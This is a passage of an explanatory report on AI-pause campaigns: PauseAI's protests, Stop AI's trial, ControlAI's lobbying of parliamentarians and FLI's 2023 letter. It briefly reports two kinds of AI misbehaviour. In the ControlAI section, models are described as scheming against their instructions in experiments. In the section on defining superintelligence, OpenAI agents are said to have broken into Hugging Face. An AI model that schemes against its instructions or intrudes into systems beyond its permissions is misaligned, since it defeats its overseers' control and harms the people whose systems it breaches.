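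PauseAI's leaders say that a treaty will almost certainly need some event to break the inertia. They want to have trained people and working chapters ready by then, because the opportunity might last only weeks. The British chapter describes a scenario in which, after a serious AI disaster that humanity survives, volunteers call every major newspaper and protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opens negotiations. In its most ambitious scenario, a million people march on Westminster.

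One forum reader put the chance of the million-strong march leading to anything at 0.5%. The reader multiplied a 50% chance that protests would keep growing at their recent rate, a 10% chance of a disaster big enough to bring out such crowds, and a 10% chance that the British government would do something as a result. Miller objected that a government is much more likely to act after a disaster, and he put the chance of the disaster at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of responding, the total would be 7.5% (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5). Even if one government responded, a treaty would still take several more steps.

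PauseAI concedes that countries agreed to hold off on human cloning without a mass movement, but says pausing AI requires one because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it.

### Teaching volunteers to lobby

About 60 volunteers from around the world came to PauseAI's first training conference, in London in June 2025, and around 80 from 15 countries came to the second, in Brussels in February 2026. For people who can't attend, PauseAI publishes guides to flyering, writing press releases and emailing someone in power. Its US Lobbying Guide is for citizens who "lack any background in lobbying or advocacy" and want to meet their representatives.

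In Britain, each local group gives a standard talk on AI risk to as many audiences as it can find, sends members to see their MP, and helps people travel to protests. Miller would like the chapter to work like the American sugar lobby, which once flooded a congressman's office with calls from people who made pumps or boxes for the industry. He imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 15 for each of Britain's 650 constituencies. Given the chapter's present size, he gave himself about a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world.

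Supporters with less time can use Activoice, PauseAI's email tool, to write to a politician in under a minute. PauseAI first used it in a campaign around the AI summit in India in early 2026, when twelve chapters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. The group isn't worried that many of these emails are clumsy, because it sees them as a way to show that voters care and leaves the argument to experts. But a one-minute email doesn't show that someone cares very much, and MPs' offices are used to getting hundreds of similar ones in a day.

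Volunteers also lobby individual politicians. The German chapter says it has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. The British chapter persuaded about 60 politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises. It also helped arrange a debate on AI safety at Westminster in December 2025, for which it sent every MP a memo and drafted parts of some speeches. Miller believes three MPs used its notes. One of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later put forward the chapter's amendment to a cybersecurity bill.

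Two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff came when the chapter screened a documentary about a failed Californian AI bill in Parliament. Miller first said the screening "helped to inform MPs and Peers", and gave the attendance figures only after a reader pressed him. PauseAI's conference at the European Parliament drew more politicians, with eight MEPs in the audience and speakers from four political families.

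### PauseAI US

Fournes has no authority over PauseAI US, which is Holly Elmore's group. It also wants a global treaty, but it campaigns for federal and state laws that would put safeguards on frontier AI as well. It relies on local groups to press lawmakers, as PauseAI does elsewhere. In *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, it advertised for volunteers who knew something about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week.

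PauseAI has said little about how it and the American group separated. In early 2026 Miller described the relationship as informal collaboration. When PauseAI appealed for money later that year, it mentioned the American group in a single line, and a reader complained that nobody could judge PauseAI without knowing how the two had developed together. A PauseAI staff member, who had joined only a few months earlier, promised a fuller account once colleagues had checked the facts. The relationship matters to donors and lawmakers, who can easily mistake one organisation for the other.

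### The London marches

PauseAI used to time its international protests to government summits. Its supporters demonstrated in 13 countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024, and PauseAI says a larger round of protests for the Paris summit of February 2025 included Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Its recent marches in London have focused more on AI companies.

On 28 February 2026, marchers passed the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google around King's Cross. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly that followed. Transformer reported that a PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

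Miller has said that attendance at PauseAI's British protests doubles roughly every seven months. A forum reader pointed out that half of the estimated 300 people at the February march seemed to have come with Pull the Plug, which would leave about 150 who wanted a pause. Miller mostly agreed, but thought 150 was a bit low because many people had come for both groups. He also said the estimate of 300 was very uncertain, since nobody could see the whole march at once.

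The march's main demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. PauseAI (2026) noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed one in principle, and it wanted the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to do the same. It also criticised the British government for not even holding a consultation on AI safety law. Asking companies to endorse a pause is a modest demand, because they can do so in principle and keep training models as before. PauseAI hoped it would be a first step towards binding international rules.

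PauseAI UK organised a march in November 2026 to call for a pause and tighter regulation. It drew hundreds of people, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. Miller had wanted his next big protest to be at least twice the size of February's, which would mean 600 people or more, so "hundreds" could mean he succeeded or fell well short. The three marchers Anadolu interviewed all feared extinction. One called for an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems and said this was separate from his worries about cybersecurity.

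### Stop the AI Race and the hunger strikes

Michael Trazzi, who directed the documentary that PauseAI screened in Parliament, leads Stop the AI Race. The group wants each company to promise to pause if all the others do. This condition avoids the usual objection that a company pausing alone would give a rival the lead.

Such a promise suits a company that prefers to match its rivals, as the players in Katja Grace's game do when the danger is moderate. But a company that thinks the danger is small would want to keep building even if all the others stopped, so it would have a reason not to sign. A single refusal is enough to release the others from the promise. The companies would also need a way to check that their rivals had stopped.

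The group marched in March 2026 and again in July, when over 200 people went from OpenAI's San Francisco offices to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That count comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, as cited in Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. The crowd included students, long-time residents and people who work in AI. By then the group was also calling for an international agreement, including China, to halt the training of larger and more capable models. People could keep using existing systems, and researchers would move to narrower uses of AI or to making it safe. The marchers shouted at company chief executives, although only governments could make such an agreement binding.

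Earlier, in September 2025, Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London, while Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI did the same outside Anthropic in San Francisco. According to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*, Reichstadter was already facing trial for chaining OpenAI's doors. Both companies carried on with their work.

### Stop AI's blockades and trial

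Stop AI's members are willing to break the law and be arrested for it. *Inside the AI resistance* (UnHerd, 2026) compares this approach to that of radical British environmentalists such as Extinction Rebellion. On 22 February 2025, Stop AI activists chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public pavement a short distance away, but the activists refused.

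One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher and the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. She pleaded necessity, arguing that she had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, testified for the defence. According to IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity*, he argued that companies developing increasingly capable systems should have to give rigorous safety guarantees. The jury convicted her in June 2026. Courts usually accept a plea of necessity only if the harm was imminent and the defendant had no lawful alternative. The second condition is hard to meet when the police have just offered protesters a place on the pavement.

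The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her sentence on 14 August and is thought to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the verdict showed that protesters can't endanger public safety for their cause, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta*.

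Kaufmyn now wants to concentrate on City Hall because its legislators, she said, are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She is especially hopeful about Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, who knew her from a local college. No city can impose the permanent international ban that Stop AI wants, but a city council could declare its support for one.

In late 2025 Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner, 27, hit another leader during a disagreement about the organisation, according to that leader. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. Its members feared that he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. Fortune reports that OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack happened, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Critics have since used the episode against the whole movement.

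After someone attacked Sam Altman's home in April 2026, one of Fortune's interviewees said that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, told Fortune that it is easy to confuse people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. In the autumn he told the Guardian that more people might turn to violence if governments ignored demands for accountability. The two remarks are consistent, since lawful campaigns give people a nonviolent way to act on their fears.

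Stop AI's tactics are spreading. In August 2026, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

### Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies

Pull the Plug confronts companies, but its main demand is that the British government pay for citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts, discuss the subject and decide what should happen. Pull the Plug says that it is not against AI, and that it will hold an assembly itself if the government won't.

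The demand for a citizens' assembly leaves the outcome open. An assembly could vote for a pause, compensation for artists whose work trained the models, or more AI in hospitals, and PauseAI would be happy with only some of these. Transformer's reporter also noted that earlier movements on climate and economics had asked for citizens' assemblies, rarely with much success.

Pull the Plug has about 300 members, mostly aged between 20 and 40, according to the Guardian. An anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds it. In autumn 2026, four of its activists got into a dinner at a London hotel where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking. Two of them unfurled a banner and shouted while another filmed, and staff threw them out. Another member climbed on a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. The dinner audience was small, but the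 videos are meant for people at home who feel powerless about AI.

Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to turn the public against the movement and give AI companies an excuse to treat campaigners as criminals. Some of Pull the Plug's activists previously worked with Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and one had glued herself to roads. PauseAI calls people in this role "rebels", a term from a theory of social movements in which rebels force an issue on to the agenda while others organise ordinary citizens. PauseAI accepts that movements need both, but doesn't want to be mistaken for the rebels.

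### Irreplaceable's walkout

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, an American nonprofit, in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes the group's walkout on 20 October, with rallies in 50 US cities and on college campuses. The protesters wanted a pause in AI development while the public and Congress decided on rules for it. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, with signs such as "Water For People, Not Data Centers". One speaker was from Stop the AI Race.

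The group took the name of its demand from the nuclear freeze campaign, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable recalls the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982 and says that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". That makes the protest sound more decisive than it was. President Reagan opposed the freeze and neither superpower adopted it, although they agreed in 1987 to scrap a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed to that agreement.

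Irreplaceable supports its case with quotations from people inside the industry, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Its appeal also covers jobs, privacy, the climate and people's "backyards", which are common reasons for opposing data centres. People who dismiss the risk of extinction could still walk out over any of these concerns.

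### What unions and climate groups add, and what they blur

Alliances give small AI groups access to people who already know how to organise. Irreplaceable's walkout had 18 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Women's March. Several partners are openly progressive, so a Republican senator might take the coalition's call for a freeze less seriously. PauseAI tries to stay out of party politics to avoid this problem. Humans in Control, a cross-party group that is also a partner, may be uncomfortable working alongside them.

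| Protest | Groups behind it | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 28 February 2026 | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| The same, with the assembly | The same | 500 over the day | Pull the Plug, an organiser |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Stop the AI Race | Over 200 | San Francisco Chronicle |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable and 18 partners | About two dozen | KQED |
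| London, November 2026 | PauseAI UK | Hundreds | Yeni Şafak |

The October rally drew only about two dozen people despite its long list of partners. Comparing it with July is a little unfair, since it was held on a Tuesday and was one of many rallies that day. Still, more people would probably have come if the unions and campaigns behind it had urged their Bay Area members to attend.

The February march in London drew a broad coalition. Transformer's reporter met picture-book illustrators who accused AI of stealing their work, a musician who wanted a licence for each legitimate use of AI, and many people who complained about data centres and water. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple over its App Store, hardly mentioned AI. PauseAI's leaders talked about threats to humanity's existence. Fournes told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, which was to slow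 down. But a musician worried about copyright might accept a deal that paid artists and left the companies free to train whatever they liked.

PauseAI UK called the event the March for AI Safety, while its fellow organiser Extinction Rebellion UK titled its account *March Against the Machines* (2026). That account ends by recommending several groups, including PauseAI and the Together Alliance, which says its members represent over 7 million people. The alliance marches for "unity against division", so few of those people have joined it to campaign for a pause on AI.

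Climate groups sometimes protest against AI companies for reasons that have little to do with AI. When Sunrise Movement members gathered outside Altman's house, they mainly objected to his support for President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". Job losses and data centres' energy use were minor themes, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*.

PauseAI uses more familiar worries to attract people. Its second international campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with unemployment and moves on to catastrophe. The French chapter found six partner organisations for the campaign, held demonstrations in three cities and estimates that supporters sent more than 1,000 emails.

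By the end of 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug had separate marches. Pull the Plug called its march for 5 December, starting outside the BBC, and kept the name March Against the Machines. *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offers places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Its reasons for marching include misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and data centres, but not superintelligence or extinction. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull the Plug invites marchers to an assembly afterwards to discuss the results of what it calls the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

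## How does ControlAI lobby lawmakers?

PauseAI leaves much of the lobbying to other organisations, and the busiest of these in Britain is ControlAI. Its staff meet lawmakers individually, explain why superintelligence might kill everyone, and ask them to take a public position.

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. He had been a technology policy consultant in Brussels and then, from June 2022, head of strategy and governance at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to The Org's *Andrea Miotti*. Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture, now directs ControlAI's American work. ControlAI is a company limited by guarantee in the United Kingdom and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, so it can lobby without limit in both countries.

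ControlAI had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, and only about three of them dealt with British lawmakers. These figures come from an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer, and ControlAI commented on a draft, so the assessment is friendly, though both writers disclose the conflict of interest.

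ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then try to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including politicians, civil servants and journalists, and ask each for a public commitment.

### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI usually makes first contact by emailing a lawmaker who has never heard of it. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work with British parliamentarians, started by looking for members with an interest in AI. This was slow, and more of the other members than she expected were willing to accept a 45-minute briefing. Most had little help with the subject, since an MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some peers have none. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García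 Martínez, 2025) advises campaigners to keep writing to people who don't answer, which García Martínez did relentlessly without making anyone angry.

Two advisers usually attend the briefing. They begin by handing over the 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The lawmaker reads the names and tends to ask what has worried these people, whereas a lobbyist's unsupported claim would invite doubt. The advisers then explain that engineers write ordinary software line by line but train a neural network on data, and understand little of what happens inside it. García Martínez summarises this as AI being "grown, not built". She also brings press cuttings, accounts of experiments in which models schemed against their instructions, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of people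 wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

Some lawmakers suspect that company bosses talk about extinction to attract investors. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn people, and that some employees have risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a reasonable answer to that suspicion. But a list of worried experts doesn't show how many others disagree, so a lawmaker who knows only the list may think the field is more united than it is.

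At the end of a meeting, the advisers ask the lawmaker to sign a statement and to name a colleague who might be interested. The first signatures were the hardest to get. Several MPs and staff had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls that support grew steadily from about 10 names to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. One in three of the lawmakers she briefed had signed by May 2025, and about one in two had by early 2026.

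By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That means around 46 of the 650 MPs had signed, or 7%, while a majority requires 326. The campaign's supporters say it took sixteen months, counting from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make it twenty months.

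Many of the 125 signatories probably signed without a briefing. lgonza reports just over 160 meetings with lawmakers, and a success rate of 48.5% among those who had not already signed. Even if no one had signed before their meeting, the meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures (0.485 × 160). The other signatories signed by email or before their meeting began. García Martínez's account of how a briefing changes minds doesn't apply to them, though they may have understood the subject well.

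ControlAI also has a website tool that people use to write to their representatives. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counted more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in Britain and the United States, or about five each. lgonza estimates that emails from British subscribers led directly to between 5 and 10 signatures, so most signatures have come through personal contact.

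### What the signatories agreed to

The signatories of ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company chiefs have called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction. They praise specialised AI for its uses in science and medicine, but say that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They ask the government to act by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

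Lawmakers who sign therefore publicly accept that superintelligence is a security threat and call for binding law on the most powerful models. They can agree that experts have warned of extinction without sharing those experts' estimate of the danger. Signing does not commit them to supporting a ban, a pause or a particular bill.

Labour MPs could also sign without opposing their own government. Labour had promised binding regulation in 2024 and hadn't delivered it, so MPs who signed were asking ministers to keep that promise.

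ControlAI itself wants a ban. García Martínez writes that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that she and her colleagues began arguing for a ban as lawmakers came to understand the issue. Campaigners commonly ask for a small commitment before a large one, but this makes the signature count easy to misread. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign. He then listed its proposals, starting with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, so a listener could easily have concluded that all of those parliamentarians wanted the ban.

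ControlAI has been more direct in Canada. Signatories of the Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* ask their government to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence, with checks on whether countries comply. One MP signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois group.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, prevent anyone from building it in Britain, and champion an international agreement against it. Other peers also made points from ControlAI's pitch, according to the official transcript reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Baroness Foster explained that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than building them piece by piece. Lord Goldsmith repeated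 a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people understand perhaps 3% of how these systems work. García Martínez uses the same remark in her briefings. Baroness Ritchie said ControlAI's advisers had told her that no technical solution was in sight.

Twelve people spoke that day besides the minister, and nine of them are on ControlAI's list of supporters, though some may have joined it afterwards. Their speeches are good evidence that lawmakers remember what ControlAI tells them, but weak evidence of what the rest of the House thinks.

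Even the supporters had different priorities. Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, wanted governments to agree on a definition of AGI because he thought regulation would otherwise always lag behind the technology. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American companies. Baroness Bennett, a Green who isn't on the list, doubted that language models would reach human-level intelligence and spoke mostly about power cuts and damaged undersea cables.

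Lord Leong, replying for the government, said regulators should deal with most AI at the point where people use it. A health regulator would check a diagnostic tool, for instance, but no regulator would check the general model behind it. Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong said the government was still consulting experts on the level at which to regulate.

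Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January with a question about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI. This time only four of the ten speakers before the minister were on its list, and about half of the ten opposed a moratorium or doubted it would work. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Tarassenko had discussed the idea with colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce it. He suggested a consultation on regulating general AI, including whether companies should have to open their models to safety testers. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would stand in the way.

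Lord Markham feared that if the West stopped developing AI, North Korea or al-Qaeda would develop it first. Hunt had proposed an international agreement rather than a one-sided halt, but if hostile states ignored the agreement, the West would be in much the same position. Hunt answered that countries had managed to agree on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally difficult times.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, declined to speculate about legislation and described the government's investments in AI. Neither debate ended in a vote, because the Lords doesn't vote on questions of this kind. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP and another of ControlAI's supporters, raised the subject again on 3 February. Leong answered that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to Parallel Parliament. Fortune (2026) reported that by the end of July Berger was leading the campaign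 for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat, and that more than 125 lawmakers supported it. If that figure was up to date, recruitment had slowed considerably since May.

### From an amendment to a bill

A parliamentarian once stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what they could do, and since then she has tried to suggest practical steps early in meetings. One such step was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted with ControlAI's input in March 2026. It would let ministers shut down data centres or AI models in an emergency, and eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. Clement-Jones later proposed a shutdown power in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

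ControlAI had meanwhile focused more on a bill of its own. Parliamentary lawyers helped it write a complete draft, which it presented to the prime minister's office, and it used its website to look for an MP to introduce the bill. The actor and broadcaster Stephen Fry endorsed the bill and urged MPs to take it up. On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban superintelligence in Britain. Miotti calls it "ControlAI's UK bill". The text had probably changed by then, since ControlAI had earlier described its draft as a bill to regulate frontier AI.

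Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published the letter. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among others. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

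The letter is a better measure of support for a ban than the campaign statement. Even if everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, roughly a quarter of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters had not yet signed the letter. Some may have missed it, as it went out just after Jacob Coxon issued a warning on leaving Anthropic. ControlAI could respond to the warning within days because it already had a bill in Parliament and a list of sympathetic lawmakers. PauseAI hopes to use a crisis in the same way, but with crowds and phone calls.

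Most of these lawmakers were backbenchers or peers, who can embarrass a government but rarely make it legislate. Official records show only about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, but it clearly has much better access to Parliament than to the people who decide which bills Parliament debates.

### Work in the United States and Canada

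ControlAI began briefing Congress in mid-2025, with little more than one full-time employee. It says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and congressional staff, though most were staff. By May 2026 it had met 18 members in person, along with staff from more than 90 offices. Briefing staff is still useful because they do much of the reading and drafting for their members, but they can't sign a statement or sponsor a bill.

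In September 2026 Miotti said that ControlAI had shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. The bill would prohibit superintelligence but let companies continue working on other AI, including for defence. ControlAI describes itself as strictly non-partisan in Washington and doesn't support moratoriums on data centres, because they don't address the risk of extinction. This distinguishes it from groups such as Irreplaceable, which also appeals to opponents of data centres.

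Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own legislation to ban superintelligence. Miotti welcomed it but did not claim any part in it. Reports that ControlAI advised Sanders remain unconfirmed. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Sanders also planned to pause AI development more broadly. If ControlAI did advise him, he seems to have gone further than it wanted.

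One ControlAI staff member met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months. Canada's Parliament then held hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where Miotti and Leahy testified alongside Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. ControlAI has another staff member in Germany and plans to work in every G7 country. By June 2026 it had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries. Its signatures from British politicians help abroad, because staff in Ottawa or Berlin can tell a nervous politician that dozens of others have already taken the risk of signing.

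### Why Miotti rejects pacing

After Coxon's warning, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing AI development. Miotti replied in an article for the British radio station LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. He describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He thinks governments must prohibit it worldwide if that is what companies are building.

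If the companies would otherwise build superintelligence in 2030, but agree at the end of 2026 to work at half speed, they would finish around 2034. If superintelligence kills everyone whenever it arrives, the agreement would delay those deaths by about four years. People who favour pacing would say that researchers could use those years to learn how to control it. ControlAI's case therefore depends on García Martínez's claim that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably for the foreseeable future.

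Miotti goes too far in saying that a slowdown would do nothing, because even a modest chance of solving the problem in the extra time would lower the risk. But a slowdown sets no point at which companies must stop. If the research failed, they would still reach superintelligence, just later. A ban would at least require them to wait. A government could also slow frontier development now and ban superintelligence outright.

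ControlAI has a political reason to ask only for a ban on superintelligence. Hunt assured the Lords that he was "no Luddite", and many of ControlAI's supporters want AI for hospitals, science and economic growth. They can back the ban without asking companies to slow down the products that ministers are trying to attract, whereas pacing would affect every frontier model, including those lawmakers like.

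Miotti also differs from PauseAI over how to enforce an international ban. PauseAI wants a world agency that licenses and inspects training runs. Miotti rejects a global regulator and prefers a coalition of strong countries that would ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. These countries would begin with bilateral agreements, backed by deterrence and the West's control over the supply of advanced chips. In ControlAI's impact report, he also mentions inspections and sanctions, which governments use against the spread of nuclear weapons.

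### The difficulty of drawing the line

A ban that covers only superintelligence depends heavily on how the term is defined. Miotti defines it by what a system could do to humanity, and a regulator can't safely wait to find that out. In a Lords answer on 26 January 2026, the government called the definition a matter of "ongoing debate" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

Tarassenko offered the Lords a more precise scale, developed by researchers at Google DeepMind. It has five levels, from roughly the ability of an unskilled person to better than every human, and ranks narrow and general systems separately. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is already at the top level for its narrow task. A ban on top-level AI therefore has to specify general systems, or it would outlaw a tool that biologists use every day. Tarassenko put general AI at the lowest level in January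 and expected the next generation of models to reach the second. He was more concerned about regulating that step, which a ban at the fifth level wouldn't cover.

The March 2026 amendment used a different description: "systems that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face arguably met part of this description, but they didn't upend international stability, and few people would call them superintelligent. A company accused of breaking such a law could argue for years over each phrase.

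ControlAI has a partial answer, because it wants more than the ban. Clement-Jones told the Lords that it also wants to prohibit dangerous capabilities, require companies to show a system is safe before deploying it, and license advanced AI. A regulator could then step in well before a model reached superintelligence. But these rules would also restrict models that nobody considers superintelligent, including some that companies want to sell. The proposal would then lose some of the narrowness that attracts politicians who support the industry.

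Baroness Harding reminded the Lords that Britain had once set a limit on research before scientists could reach it. In 1984 a committee under Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old, when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted forty years and is easy to apply because anyone can count days. The closest equivalent for AI is probably training compute, which is as easy to count but a much rougher guide to the danger.

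## What do the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do?

Newer campaigners take many of their texts from two older American nonprofits. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes open letters and lobbies governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an international agreement that would ban certain AI models based on how much computing power is used to train them.

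Five people founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. The institute's *Our people* page now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive and Tegmark as founder and chair. Some reference works still call Tegmark president, a title he held for years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Team* page lists Malo Bourgon as chief executive, Nate Soares as president and Eliezer Yudkowsky as co-founder.

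### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) dates its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

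The laboratories were supposed to use the time to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and independent auditors would check that companies followed them. Any system built under the rules had to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Work on making existing models more accurate or easier to understand could continue. The signatories also wanted governments to create regulators for AI, track large stocks of computing power, and make companies liable for the harm their systems caused.

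The signatories based one of their arguments on a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and might have to limit how fast they increased training compute. The signatories agreed and said that point had come.

More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) covered the letter on 29 March, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The early signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, who now works for ControlAI. Not everyone who signed agreed with the main demand. Mostaque said he doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea, and the psychologist Gary Marcus signed mainly because he was worried about AI-generated propaganda.

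No pause followed, as Musk had predicted, and he later founded his own AI company, xAI. The letter had no legal force, so any company that stopped would have had to trust its competitors to stop too. The threshold would also have restricted OpenAI more than most of its rivals. OpenAI had already built GPT-4, so its next frontier model would have been over the limit, while most rivals could have spent the six months catching up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, OpenAI could have observed much of the pause without changing its plans. The letter proposed that governments step in, but they had no law ready for this, and most had barely begun to consider one.

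Some critics thought the letter dealt with the wrong dangers. It cited a well-known paper on the harms of large language models, and several of its authors, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, objected to the way FLI used their work. They said the letter distracted people from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said.

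This is partly unfair, since the letter mentioned propaganda and job losses, and liability rules would help people harmed by today's systems. But the critics were right about the main demand. A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have left GPT-4 and weaker models in use and done nothing about whatever harm they were causing. Yudkowsky, by contrast, did not sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* that the pause should be worldwide and indefinite.

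### The October 2025 statement

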